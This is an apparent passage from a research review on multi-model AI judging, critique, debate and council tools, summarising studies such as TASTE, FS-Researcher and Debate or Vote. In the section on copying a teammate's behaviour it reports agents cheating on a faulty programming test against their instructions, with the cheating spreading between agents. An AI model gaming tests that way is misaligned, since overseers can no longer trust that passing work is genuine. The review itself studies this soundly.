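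Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models rate open-ended answers as people do. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models (which score responses during training) and 4 AI judges. The scores followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed or where responses were of similar quality.

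A reader who relies on AI judges to choose between two good drafts is in this situation. When responses have nearly the same average rating, small random differences decide their order, so the correlation would drop even if a judge's accuracy had not changed. The drop therefore does not prove that the judges get worse there. But an AI judge still gives a confident score whether or not people would share its preference, so several judges with the same preference could agree on one draft while readers were evenly divided.

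### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to research is a harder test of judgement, since nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal, with strong confidence, at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

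Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. Kimi K3 reached 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time, so general ability evidently does not carry over to this task, at least as this test measures it.

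Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They compared each label with scores from two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original researcher, often combining one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. The estimate is 83% when limited to pairs in which the same second researcher scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs meet that condition.

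The gap between people and models also depends on four proposals that appear ten times each. Without them, Baig and colleagues put human agreement at about 70% and Fable 5's at 62%. The 77% figure also comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

Some of the models' failures have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

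A reader commenting on the version of *TASTE* posted to LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The reader calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. The schedule supports the ten-minute figure, since it allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The labels are therefore first impressions refined by a short discussion, and a model that disagreed with them might sometimes be right.

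A panel cannot add much when its members are this close to chance. If two independent judges each match the experts on 60% of pairs, they will disagree on 48% of pairs, and when they agree they will match the experts 69% of the time (0.36 / 0.52). Correlated errors would reduce that gain.

Models also differ from researchers in the work they propose. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. They often found the right topics and methods but seldom the specific approach. Unpublished ideas may still be good, so the comparison measures similarity to human researchers more than quality. Still, the result suggests that agreement among models on a research plan is weak evidence that specialists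 would choose it.

### Four kinds of disputed case

The table shows four disputes that could each split a panel two to one. The sonnet and rock questions come from Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the choice between proposals is modelled on TASTE, and both metaphors appear in the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

| What the systems disagree about | Kind of dispute | What would resolve it |
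|---|---|---|
| Whether a sonnet has 14 lines or 12 | Fact | Looking it up (the answer is 14) |
| Whether the most common rock in Earth's crust is granite or mafic rock, such as basalt | Ambiguous wording | Asking whether the user means continental crust (granite) or oceanic crust (mafic rock) |
| Whether to fund the more important research project or the one more likely to succeed | Contested value | A decision by whoever is responsible for the money |
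| Whether to compare time to a river or a thief | Style | The writer's preference, or keeping both |

The vote count is the same in every row, so a reader has to look at the reasons behind the answers. Asking each system which meaning it assumed will often expose ambiguous wording. If the systems still disagree after the question has been made precise, the reader can then check their sources. If they agree on both the meaning and the facts but still give different answers, the dispute is probably about values or style, and another vote will only show which preference is more common among the models.

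Disagreements among human experts have similarly mixed causes. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 26% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, which more reading could fix. Another 11% came from confusing text or from uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 23% they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave. The disputes in the last group are about facts, but no reference work contains the answer, so someone would have to run the experiment.

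One question can also combine several kinds of dispute. Whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages depends partly on which region and centuries the user means. Specifying "western Europe, 500 to 800" would settle that. The answer also depends on which institutions and scholarship survived there, and historical sources could settle much of that. Two systems could agree on both points and still differ over whether the collapse of Roman institutions matters more than the intellectual progress made elsewhere, which is for the reader to decide.

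## Controlled experiments on giving AI systems different roles in research and writing

In the tests described so far, each system answered or judged the same item. Tools for research and writing more often divide the work. A searcher gathers sources, a drafter writes, a critic lists faults, a source checker compares the draft's claims with its sources, and an editor revises the text. One model can fill all these roles, with a different prompt for each. The roles often conflict because the critic is expected to object, so a reader has to work out whether an objection reflects a mistake in the draft or only the critic's instructions.

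### How separate roles could help

Separate roles give each task its own context window, which is the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. A system that has just read fifty web pages has little room left to plan and write a long report, but a separate writer can start from a short set of notes.

A critic that receives only the finished text can also notice gaps that would puzzle a reader. The drafter may miss them because the plan and notes still in its context supply the missing information.

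Finally, the critic may have learned things in training that the drafter did not, which requires a different model. A new session with the same model is enough for separate memory and a fresh look, because it starts with an empty context. But if the drafter has learned a false claim about vitamin D, a critic that runs on the same model has probably learned it too.

### Separating research from writing

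In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one agent does both the research and the writing. Their system normally splits this work between two agents that run on the same model. A context builder searches the web, saves the pages it reads and writes notes that link to them. A report writer, which has no web access, then uses the notes to write the report, one section per session.

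Zhu and colleagues tested the system on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks in 22 fields, with an AI judge scoring the reports. With GPT-5 in both roles, the system scored 52.76. When the researchers merged the two roles into one agent, the score fell to 42.41. Insight fell most, by 16.9 points, followed by comprehensiveness (11.1), readability (6.5) and instruction following (5.8). GPT-5 did all the work in both versions, so different knowledge cannot explain the gap. The researchers think the merged agent started writing too early and had to split its context between web pages and the report.

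The merged agent also had less time. It had three rounds and had to deliver a finished report in each, while the pair had three rounds for research alone, followed by as many writing sessions as the writer needed. Another of the study's tests suggests that the extra sessions matter. When the writer kept its separate role and used the same notes, but wrote the whole report in one go, the score was 47.63, a drop about half as large as the one from merging the roles. The versions may also have faced different tasks. Zhu and colleagues say these comparisons used ten sampled tasks, yet the full system's score in them, 52.76, is the same as its score on all 100.

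With GPT-5, the two-agent system scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research on report quality as rated by an AI judge (52.76 to 49.71), but its citation accuracy was lower (60% to 78%). The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to GPT-5's tendency to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, which makes it hard to match each one to a claim. On 100 questions with checkable answers, the two-agent system was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-5 in its developer's own research setup. The system's advantage therefore does not depend only on the judge's preferences, but this comparison is between whole systems and does not isolate the effect of the roles.

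### Adding and removing roles

Adding roles does not always improve the text. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing literature reviews in which GPT-4o mini fills every role. One agent drafts an outline, others write the subsections, an editor smooths the whole text, and a reviewer can send work back up to three times. Reviews produced with the editor scored slightly higher on breadth and relevance than those produced without it, but slightly lower on most other measures.

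Go and colleagues also tried adding a researcher agent, which turned each paper's abstract into a list of findings that the other agents used instead. This tended to lower the scores, again mostly by a little. They suggest that an abstract is already a dense summary and gains nothing from further processing. Information can also be lost each time one role hands work to another.

All grading of these versions was automated. Prometheus 2, a small language model, rated the writing, GPT-4o mini checked the citations, and other scores measured overlap with a human-written review. An editor that rewords sentences could lower the overlap without making the text worse.

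The full system scored much higher than a single prompt on citation quality, at 0.76 against 0.14 on computer science reviews. But the citation measure penalises short texts. It multiplies the share of adequately supported claims by 1 − e^(−0.01n), where n is the average number of claims per review. This factor is 0.18 for reviews with 20 claims and 0.86 for reviews with 200, so a single prompt that produced short reviews would score badly even if every citation were right.

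In another test, Go and colleagues replaced the reviewer with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, so that a different model checked GPT-4o mini's work. Citation quality went from 0.76 to 0.77 on the computer science reviews and stayed at 0.73 on reviews from other fields. The rating for structure rose by 0.09 in the first set and fell by 0.16 in the second. Any knowledge Gemma had that GPT-4o mini lacked made little difference here. The study did not test the system without a reviewer, so it is unclear how much the reviewer contributed.

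Roles had larger effects in a task that resembles a critic's job. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) asked systems to list the weaknesses of machine learning papers, then compared each list with the limitations acknowledged in the paper and the criticisms posted by its human reviewers. An extractor collected the limitations acknowledged throughout the paper, an analyser looked for flaws in the method, a reviewer imitated a peer reviewer, and a citation agent drew on related papers. A coordinator then merged their lists. The table gives the share of known limitations that GPT-4o mini found.

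| Roles | Known limitations found |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no separate roles | 49.4% |
| Extractor alone | 43.4% |
| Extractor, analyser and coordinator | 30.8% |
| Extractor, analyser, reviewer and coordinator | 57.9% |
| The same four roles plus the citation agent | 64.9% |
| The same four roles plus an agent that builds a graph of the paper's concepts | 14.2% |

When the analyser was added, the share of known limitations found fell by 12.6 percentage points, while the average rating for soundness rose from 2.30 to 3.30. The coordinator was added at the same step, so some of the loss could come from merging the lists. Adding the reviewer then nearly doubled the share found. The citation agent raised the share further, but it also brought in text from other papers, which the single prompt did not receive. The fairest comparison is therefore between the single prompt and the version with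 a reviewer but no citation agent, which had the same input and showed a gain of 8.4 points.

Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, found 62.0% of known limitations with one prompt and 66.5% with three roles, though again only the version with roles had text from related papers. With nine roles, it found 49.8%. Al Azher and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the additional agents.

GPT-4o mini also did the grading, by deciding whether each pair of limitations matched. Two people checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 98% and 95% of them, so the matching seems sound. But the main score doesn't penalize wrong criticisms, so a longer list can raise the score but cannot lower it. The researchers chose this because a criticism may be valid even if nobody has made it before.

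### Reviewing and revising short fiction

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of blind peer review for fiction. Three copies of a model, each with a different persona such as "Ecological Writer", wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words from the same prompt. They commented on each other's drafts and then revised their own. No copy was shown the others' revisions, to keep the stories from becoming alike. The personas gave the copies different instructions but no additional knowledge.

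The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B to write stories from 100 prompts and GPT-4o to judge them. On five criteria, including character depth and world-building, stories from a single copy of Llama averaged 3.40 to 3.63 out of 5, and stories from the peer review system averaged 3.96 to 4.04. Systems in which the copies could also see each other's changing drafts scored between these two. The single copy's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for peer review, so much of the gain may come from avoiding very bad stories.

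Nine students also rated stories, but only those from the peer review system. Their average ratings were close to GPT-4o's, which supports using GPT-4o to judge those stories but doesn't show whether people would prefer them to stories one copy wrote alone.

*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) studied a simpler arrangement with one writer and one editor. Gemma 2 2B wrote stories for children aged three to six, using a character, a place and other elements from a board game. An editor scored how well each story used those elements and explained its score, and the writer tried again. The table gives the average scores with five different editors.

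| Editor | First draft | After one revision | After four revisions | Share of the gain from the first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 82% | 91% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 82% | 87% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 79% | 89% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 81% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 81% | 86% | 55% |

The first revision brought the largest improvement with every editor, and with three of them it brought more than half of the total improvement. The limitations study found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini. One round of feedback improved nearly all of its ratings, but a second round lowered most of them.

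The story scores are weak evidence that the stories improved, because each editor graded work it had helped to revise. From the second round, the editor also saw the previous story and its own critique, and was asked whether the new version was better. A score could rise just because the writer had followed the editor's critique. Valdivia and Burelli showed some results to two professional writers and a designer of the game, who thought the stories had become more coherent and closer to the children's choices. This was a small, informal check with no control group.

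### Giving one system the same amount of computation

A group of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, and the extra computation can improve a result regardless of how the agents divide the work. A compute-matched comparison removes this advantage by giving the single system as much computation as the group. The single system might write several drafts and choose the best, or revise one draft several times. None of the experiments above includes this comparison.

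The peer review system costs about nine times as much to run as one copy writing alone. A fair comparison would be with one copy that writes nine stories and picks one, which could also avoid many of the very bad stories. Li and colleagues suggest that using a smaller model can offset the cost, since Llama 3.2 1B with peer review scored higher than the 3B version without it. But if cost is proportional to model size, the 1B model with peer review would still cost about three times as much as the 3B model alone.

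Questions with checkable answers provide fairer tests of whether using different models helps. In a mixture of agents, several models answer the question and another model combines their answers. According to Chen's review of earlier work, Wenzhe Li and colleagues found in 2025 that taking all the answers from the single best model, a method called Self-MoA, often works better. They attributed this to a trade-off between quality and diversity. A weaker model contributes different answers, but more of them are wrong, so mixing helps only when the models are about equally good.

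Chen found that three different models, with accuracies from 74% to 86.5%, together scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three samples from the best one. Chen divided the samples in 60 different ways, and the different models scored higher every time, by 1 to 5 points. They did better because their errors overlapped less, with a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the same one. By the formula for effective votes, three answers count as about 1.6 independent votes when they come from different models and 1.15 when they come from the same one. On competition mathematics, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the gain shrank to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

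These results support using different models of similar quality to answer factual questions. They provide less evidence about drafting and criticising, where the agents do different jobs and there may be no right answer to vote on. A critic from another developer might catch more mistakes than a second session with the drafter's own model, but a fair test would have to match the two critics for quality and computation.

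### What a critic's objection is worth

A critic is usually told to find faults, and almost any text has something to criticise, whereas two systems that answer a question separately have not been told to disagree. The context builder in FS-Researcher, for example, has a checklist that includes whether it can think of a new question that its notes do not fully answer. This is a good way to prompt more research, but the answer will nearly always be yes, so it doesn't indicate that anything in the notes is wrong.

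Suppose 20 out of 100 drafts contain a serious error. A critic objects to 18 of them, but also to 56 of the 80 sound drafts. An objection raises the chance of a serious error from 20% to only 24% (18 out of 74). The absence of an objection is more informative, since 2 of the 26 drafts without one contain a serious error, or about 8%. By comparison, when two systems that each err on 20% of two-option questions give different answers, the chance that the main system is wrong rises from 20% to 50%.

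Critics also differ in strictness. Valdivia and Burelli's five editors gave the same first drafts average scores ranging from 65% to 79%. A workflow that sends back every story scoring below 75% would return most drafts with one editor and far fewer with another.

The limitations study gives a rough measure of how many objections lack support. With three roles, only 37% of the weaknesses that Llama 3 8B listed matched anything the authors or human reviewers had mentioned. The other 63% were not necessarily false, since some may be valid points that everyone else missed. After a judge criticised the lists and the agents revised them, the proportion that matched rose to 45%. But the revised lists covered only 54% of the known limitations, down from 66%, so filtering out doubtful objections also removed some good ones.

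A critic can also be too accepting, because after reading a draft it may agree with an answer it would not have given by itself, an effect known as anchoring. In benchmark tests by Gorbett and Jana, a second model's verdict on the first model's answer was a far weaker warning than a difference between the two models' own answers. Anchoring could explain this, though these small models may simply have been bad at giving verdicts. A user can avoid anchoring by asking the second system to answer the question before showing it the draft.

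Al Azher and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical scores to lists of limitations produced by one, two, three and four agents when it rated them using only the original paper. It distinguished between the lists only after it had seen the known limitations. The researchers also cite earlier work in which AI reviewers wrote detailed, positive reviews of empty submissions.

A critic may also be too lenient toward text from its own model. In the fiction experiment, GPT-4o as judge gave its highest scores, up to 4.30 out of 5, to stories by GPT-4o. By the experiment's measures, those stories departed less from classic science fiction than stories by Llama 3.2 3B did. Li and colleagues see this as a possible case of self-preference, which earlier work has found in language models. GPT-4o's stories may also be better despite being more conventional. In the children's stories,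 the highest final score came from Gemma 2 2B editing its own work, but Llama 3.1 8B ended only two points lower and had raised its scores by more. Neither experiment measures how much of a score is due to self-preference, which would require people to rate the same stories.

### Objections that can be checked

An objection carries more weight if someone can confirm it without trusting the critic. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents a system that applies this principle to proofs in statistics papers. Its agents translate each result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does most of the writing, and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 does the reviewing. Before the system records a suspected error, another agent has to check it, if possible with a counterexample that passes Lean's checks. In a demonstration, one lemma states that x² ≥ x for every real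 number x. The system objected with x = 1/2, whose square is 1/4, so readers can see that the lemma is false without knowing how strict the critic was.

The reviewing agent matters because the first agent can introduce the error it reports. While checking one published paper, the first agent translated a proposition using definitions that made a step of the proof false. The reviewing agent rejected the translation and noted that the mistake was not in the paper.

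She and Wang tested the system on 23 results from the uncorrected versions of three papers that had published corrections. It found every published error and recorded problems in 13 of the results. The researchers checked by hand the problems that the corrections did not mention, and found no false alarms. That is encouraging, but with only 13 results, a system with a 10% rate of false alarms would also produce none about a quarter of the time.

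She and Wang also gave the same papers to Claude Opus 5.5 alone. The full system classified all 23 results correctly, compared with 20 for a single agent that could use Lean and 21 for a chat without tools. Claude agents graded the answers using written rules, and the researchers checked the grading. The single agent and the chat both found the published errors but missed some conditions that the theorems needed. This comparison did not control for compute either. The full system cost $36 to $65 per paper, which She and Wang acknowledge is more than using the model directly. Running the single agent several times and combining its findings might have closed some of the gap.

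The system also has a fact checker, which compares the final report with the records of the checks. It flagged 224 problems in 14 draft reports, 9 to 25 in each. Fourteen were major, such as a recommendation that no reviewing agent had made. Most of the others were smaller, such as wrong line numbers. She and Wang do not report how many of these objections were mistaken. Even if all of them were right, the number of objections would be a poor guide to how serious the problems were, since the two reports with no major problems still drew 10 and 18.

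## Experiments in which the systems discuss before answering

When systems discuss a question, each reads the others' answers before answering again, so it can be anchored by them, just as a critic can be anchored by a draft it has read. Discussion may uncover a mistake that a vote would miss. It also removes the independence that the jury theorem requires, so agreement after discussion means something different from agreement before it.

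### The original debate procedure

Much of the later work on multi-agent debate follows a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to use them as advice and give an updated answer. This step can be repeated for several rounds, and the group's answer is the one that most copies end up with.

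In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT counted 225 gems and another counted 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrected its count of rubies but not of emeralds, and answered 560. One round later it agreed on 595, the correct total (175 + 140 + 280).

Du and colleagues measured 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems when three copies of a model debated for two rounds, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On school maths problems, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, a gap about as large as the reported uncertainty. Some debates reached the right answer although every copy had started with a wrong one, which a vote cannot do. But the copies were rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

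### Separating discussion from voting

In later experiments, more of the improvement came from voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gave seven tests to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and to five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. It compared a vote on the first answers with nine versions of debate, which differed in the number of rounds and in which copies read which answers. Voting beat the best debate version by about three percentage points with Qwen and two and a half with Llama.

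Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and the best overall debate version scored 76%. On the other six tests, that version averaged 73.4% and voting averaged 73.2%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead even when the arithmetic test is excluded. The fairest reading is that discussion did not reliably improve on voting and sometimes lowered accuracy.

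Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy gives every possible answer a weight, and each time it reads an answer, it adds one unit to that answer's weight. Suppose a copy has 6 units on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from copies with the same weights. On average, three are right, which brings the weights to 9 and 6 and keeps the chance of a correct answer at 60%. If all five are right, the chance rises to 73% (11 out of 15), and if only one is, it falls to 47% (7 out of 15). The chance can rise or fall in a single debate, but its average across debates stays the same, so the process is a martingale.

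The copies in this model count answers without judging the arguments for them, so the theorem does not prove that discussion never helps. The real copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which is consistent with copies not checking each other's reasoning.

Some copies gave the right answer during the debates and then changed it. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as a copy gave it, Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 84%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and no user has the key. A version that needs no key, in which a copy keeps its answer if it matches the majority, reached about 76%, slightly below plain voting.

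In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) controlled for the extra thinking that a debate involves. Three copies of a model spent three rounds either debating or reconsidering their own answers without seeing the others'. Debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers for all three models tested, although the gain for Llama was within the margin of error.

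| Systems | Test | Vote on first answers | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of ChatGPT | Arithmetic | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven tests | 76.9% | 73.8% (best version) |
| Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B | Average of seven tests | 72.4% | 69.9% (best version) |
| Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B | Knowledge, moral and safety questions | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge, moral and safety questions | 77.3% | 77.8% |

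Discussion had a clearer effect on agreement. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama. The share rose by 3.6 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B, the third model. Some of these questions test for an expected moral judgement or refusal rather than a fact, but the rate rose on the knowledge questions too. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided them, three debating copies amounted to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone.

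Larger groups of small models showed the same weakness. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model debated hard maths and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy revise its answer alone, and accuracy was equal or lower. The copies conformed at a high rate even when each saw only two others' answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, and in 17, a right answer had come up but was not selected as the final answer.

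### Two debates with the same votes

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then raises it by 25%. The cut brings the price down to $60 and the rise adds $15, so the coat now costs $75. A tempting wrong answer is $80. The table shows two invented debates between three systems.

| | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | $75, $75, $80 | $80, $80, $75 |
| What the third system does | Recalculates and finds that it applied the rise to $80 instead of $60 | Reads that the two changes cancel out, and drops its own calculation |
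| Final answers | $75, $75, $75 | $80, $80, $80 |

In both debates, the systems begin with a two-to-one split and end in unanimous agreement with the initial majority. The third system, the lone dissenter, corrects a mistake in the first debate but gives up a right answer in the second. A user who does not know the price cannot tell from the initial or final votes whether the majority is right.

In real debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, Batra and colleagues found that the group settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 76% both when the group's final answer was right and when it was wrong.

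Showing users the votes from before the discussion protects them from overconfidence. Suppose three independent systems, each 80% accurate, split two to one on a two-option question, and the dissenter joins the majority after a discussion. The answer is still only 80% likely to be right, but a user who sees just the final vote might think it is 98.5% likely to be right, as it would be if all three had agreed from the start.

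Reading the arguments helps when they can be checked, as with the coat. A system's account of why it changed its mind is weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues made copies of Qwen3.5-9B answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the copies that later changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one, compared with 22% when copies changed their minds alone. Much of the written reasoning therefore came after the decision. Still, the others' reasoning moved the copies about twice as far as the bare answers did, so the copies were not simply counting votes.

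### Comparing first and final disagreement as warnings

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of disagreement before and after discussion. Seven models from different providers, including Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-max, judged whether computer programs were correct. They voted separately, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. The correct answers came from running the programs on a full set of tests. The counts below are calculated from Shu's figures for the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round.

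| | First votes | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, right | 107 | 267 |
| Unanimous, wrong | 8 | 22 |
| Split, majority right | 160 | 2 |
| Split, majority wrong | 16 | 0 |

Discussion corrected two of the panel's 24 errors. Before discussion, 16 of the errors were on split votes, where a user could have noticed them. Afterwards, all 22 remaining errors were on unanimous votes. Nearly all of the change happened in the first round, which raised the share of unanimous votes from 39.5% to 95.2%.

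Split first votes were also a poor warning of error, at least on these programs. The majority was wrong on 9.1% of split votes and 7.0% of unanimous ones. Scoring each program only by whether the vote was split gives an AUROC of about 0.53 before discussion and 0.50 after it, so discussion removed a weak signal here.

The signal was probably stronger on the programs that were removed. Shu started with 600 programs and removed any for which a model's reply contained no readable verdict. The removed programs were far more likely than those kept to have had a four-to-three first vote. Across all 600, four-to-three majorities were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the rest, so a close first vote was a useful warning. It is unknown how the full panel would have settled the removed programs. Leaving out the model responsible for most of the unreadable replies produced the same increase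 in unanimity.

Shu also tested what caused the convergence, using 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version of the experiment. The models initially agreed unanimously on 43.2% of the programs. Asking each model to reconsider, with no information about the others, raised this to 83.6%, and that increase was about 80% of the one full debate produced. Showing the models each other's real verdicts without reasoning produced about 92% of the full-debate increase. When the models were instead shown random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of those that changed their verdicts moved towards the random majority.

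Reconsidering alone had less effect in Batra and colleagues' experiment than in Shu's. On questions that had divided the copies at first, about 36% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, compared with 94% to 99% after debate. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither study's figure is a general rule. But Shu's result means that a user who wants to keep the first disagreement should save the answers before asking the systems to reconsider, even if the request reveals nothing about the other systems.

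Confidence can still help identify wrong answers after debating agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined 4,020 cases in which agents reached a consensus, and 586 of them (14.6%) were wrong. A confidence-based rule calibrated on other questions would have held back 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. About 4% of the accepted answers would then have been wrong, and nearly 1,100 right answers would have needed checking.

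### Disagreement that survives

Discussion can increase disagreement among systems. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports a test of 500 questions in which one round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%. Some of the disagreement after a discussion may therefore be new, and identifying it requires a record of the systems' first answers.

Newer models also tend to keep their opinions during discussion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. The groups included Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a model chose the same option at the end as at the start. This does not contradict the tests on code and exam questions, because the political and social questions have no right answer for the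 models to converge on.

The models' statements about their agreement were much less stable. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. To find out whether the systems still disagree, a user should therefore compare their answers to the original question and ignore how politely they argue.

### When each system knows something different

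Discussion can help most when the systems have different information. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Bea. All four have the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also has one point in Bea's favour that the others lack. Each agent alone would choose Ann by three points to one, even though the combined points favour Bea by four to three. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

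Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of the company's own Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed choices such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. In each case the evidence all four shared pointed to the wrong option, while individual agents held the decisive facts. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the choices themselves were not hard.

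The agents' first answers would give little warning of error here, because agents that start from the same misleading evidence tend to agree. Discussion could have corrected them but usually did not. Anthropic compares this with human groups, in which people often withhold facts that only they have, or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed. The single agent's success suggests that people whose systems have searched different sources could take a simpler approach by collecting all the facts and having one system read them before it decides.

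### Copying a teammate's behaviour

AI systems can copy each other's behaviour as well as each other's answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating but did not always stop it. All the tasks were programming problems, but the results show how every agent in a team can come to pass a check by cheating.

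### Keeping both measurements

These results are a reason to record each system's answer, reasons and sources before the systems confer. The user can then compare those answers with the ones given after discussion. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that can work this way. Its AI jurors first score an agent's behaviour separately. Only scores that differ by more than a set amount go to a second round, and the tool records any remaining disagreement for auditors.

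Error rates measured on first answers do not carry over to disagreements that remain after discussion. Shu's panel had only two such disagreements after three rounds, and the majority was right both times, but two cases are far too few to judge by. A remaining disagreement might reflect a hard question, a difference in values or one system that rarely changes its answer, and human reviewers may have to find out which. A user who wants to treat these disagreements as a sign of error has to run the same discussion on questions with known answers and count how often the majority is wrong when the systems still disagree.

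## Evidence from research tools and review workflows in use

Some commercial research tools now compare models, but they differ in whether they show the user each model's own answer. Microsoft offers two modes that do this in Researcher, a Copilot tool that searches the web and a company's files and writes reports with citations. Perplexity, an AI search engine, offers one.

### How the commercial tools combine models

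Microsoft's Critique has a model from one company review a draft by a model from another. Microsoft's support page names GPT as the drafter and Claude as the reviewer. According to the Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the first model plans the research, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. The second checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole request and whether each key claim has a precise citation, and then produces an improved report.

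Microsoft's other mode, Council, sends the question to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model at the same time, and each writes a full report. A third model, the judge, then reads both and adds a short summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) calls this summary a "cover letter".

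Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026. Castellano explains in *What is Model Council?* that three models answer the question and a fourth, the synthesiser, combines their answers. The user can choose the three models. Shapiro writes in *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* that the synthesiser resolves discrepancies where it can and notes where the models differ.

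| | Critique | Council | Model Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | GPT writes a draft | GPT and Claude each write a report | Three models each answer |
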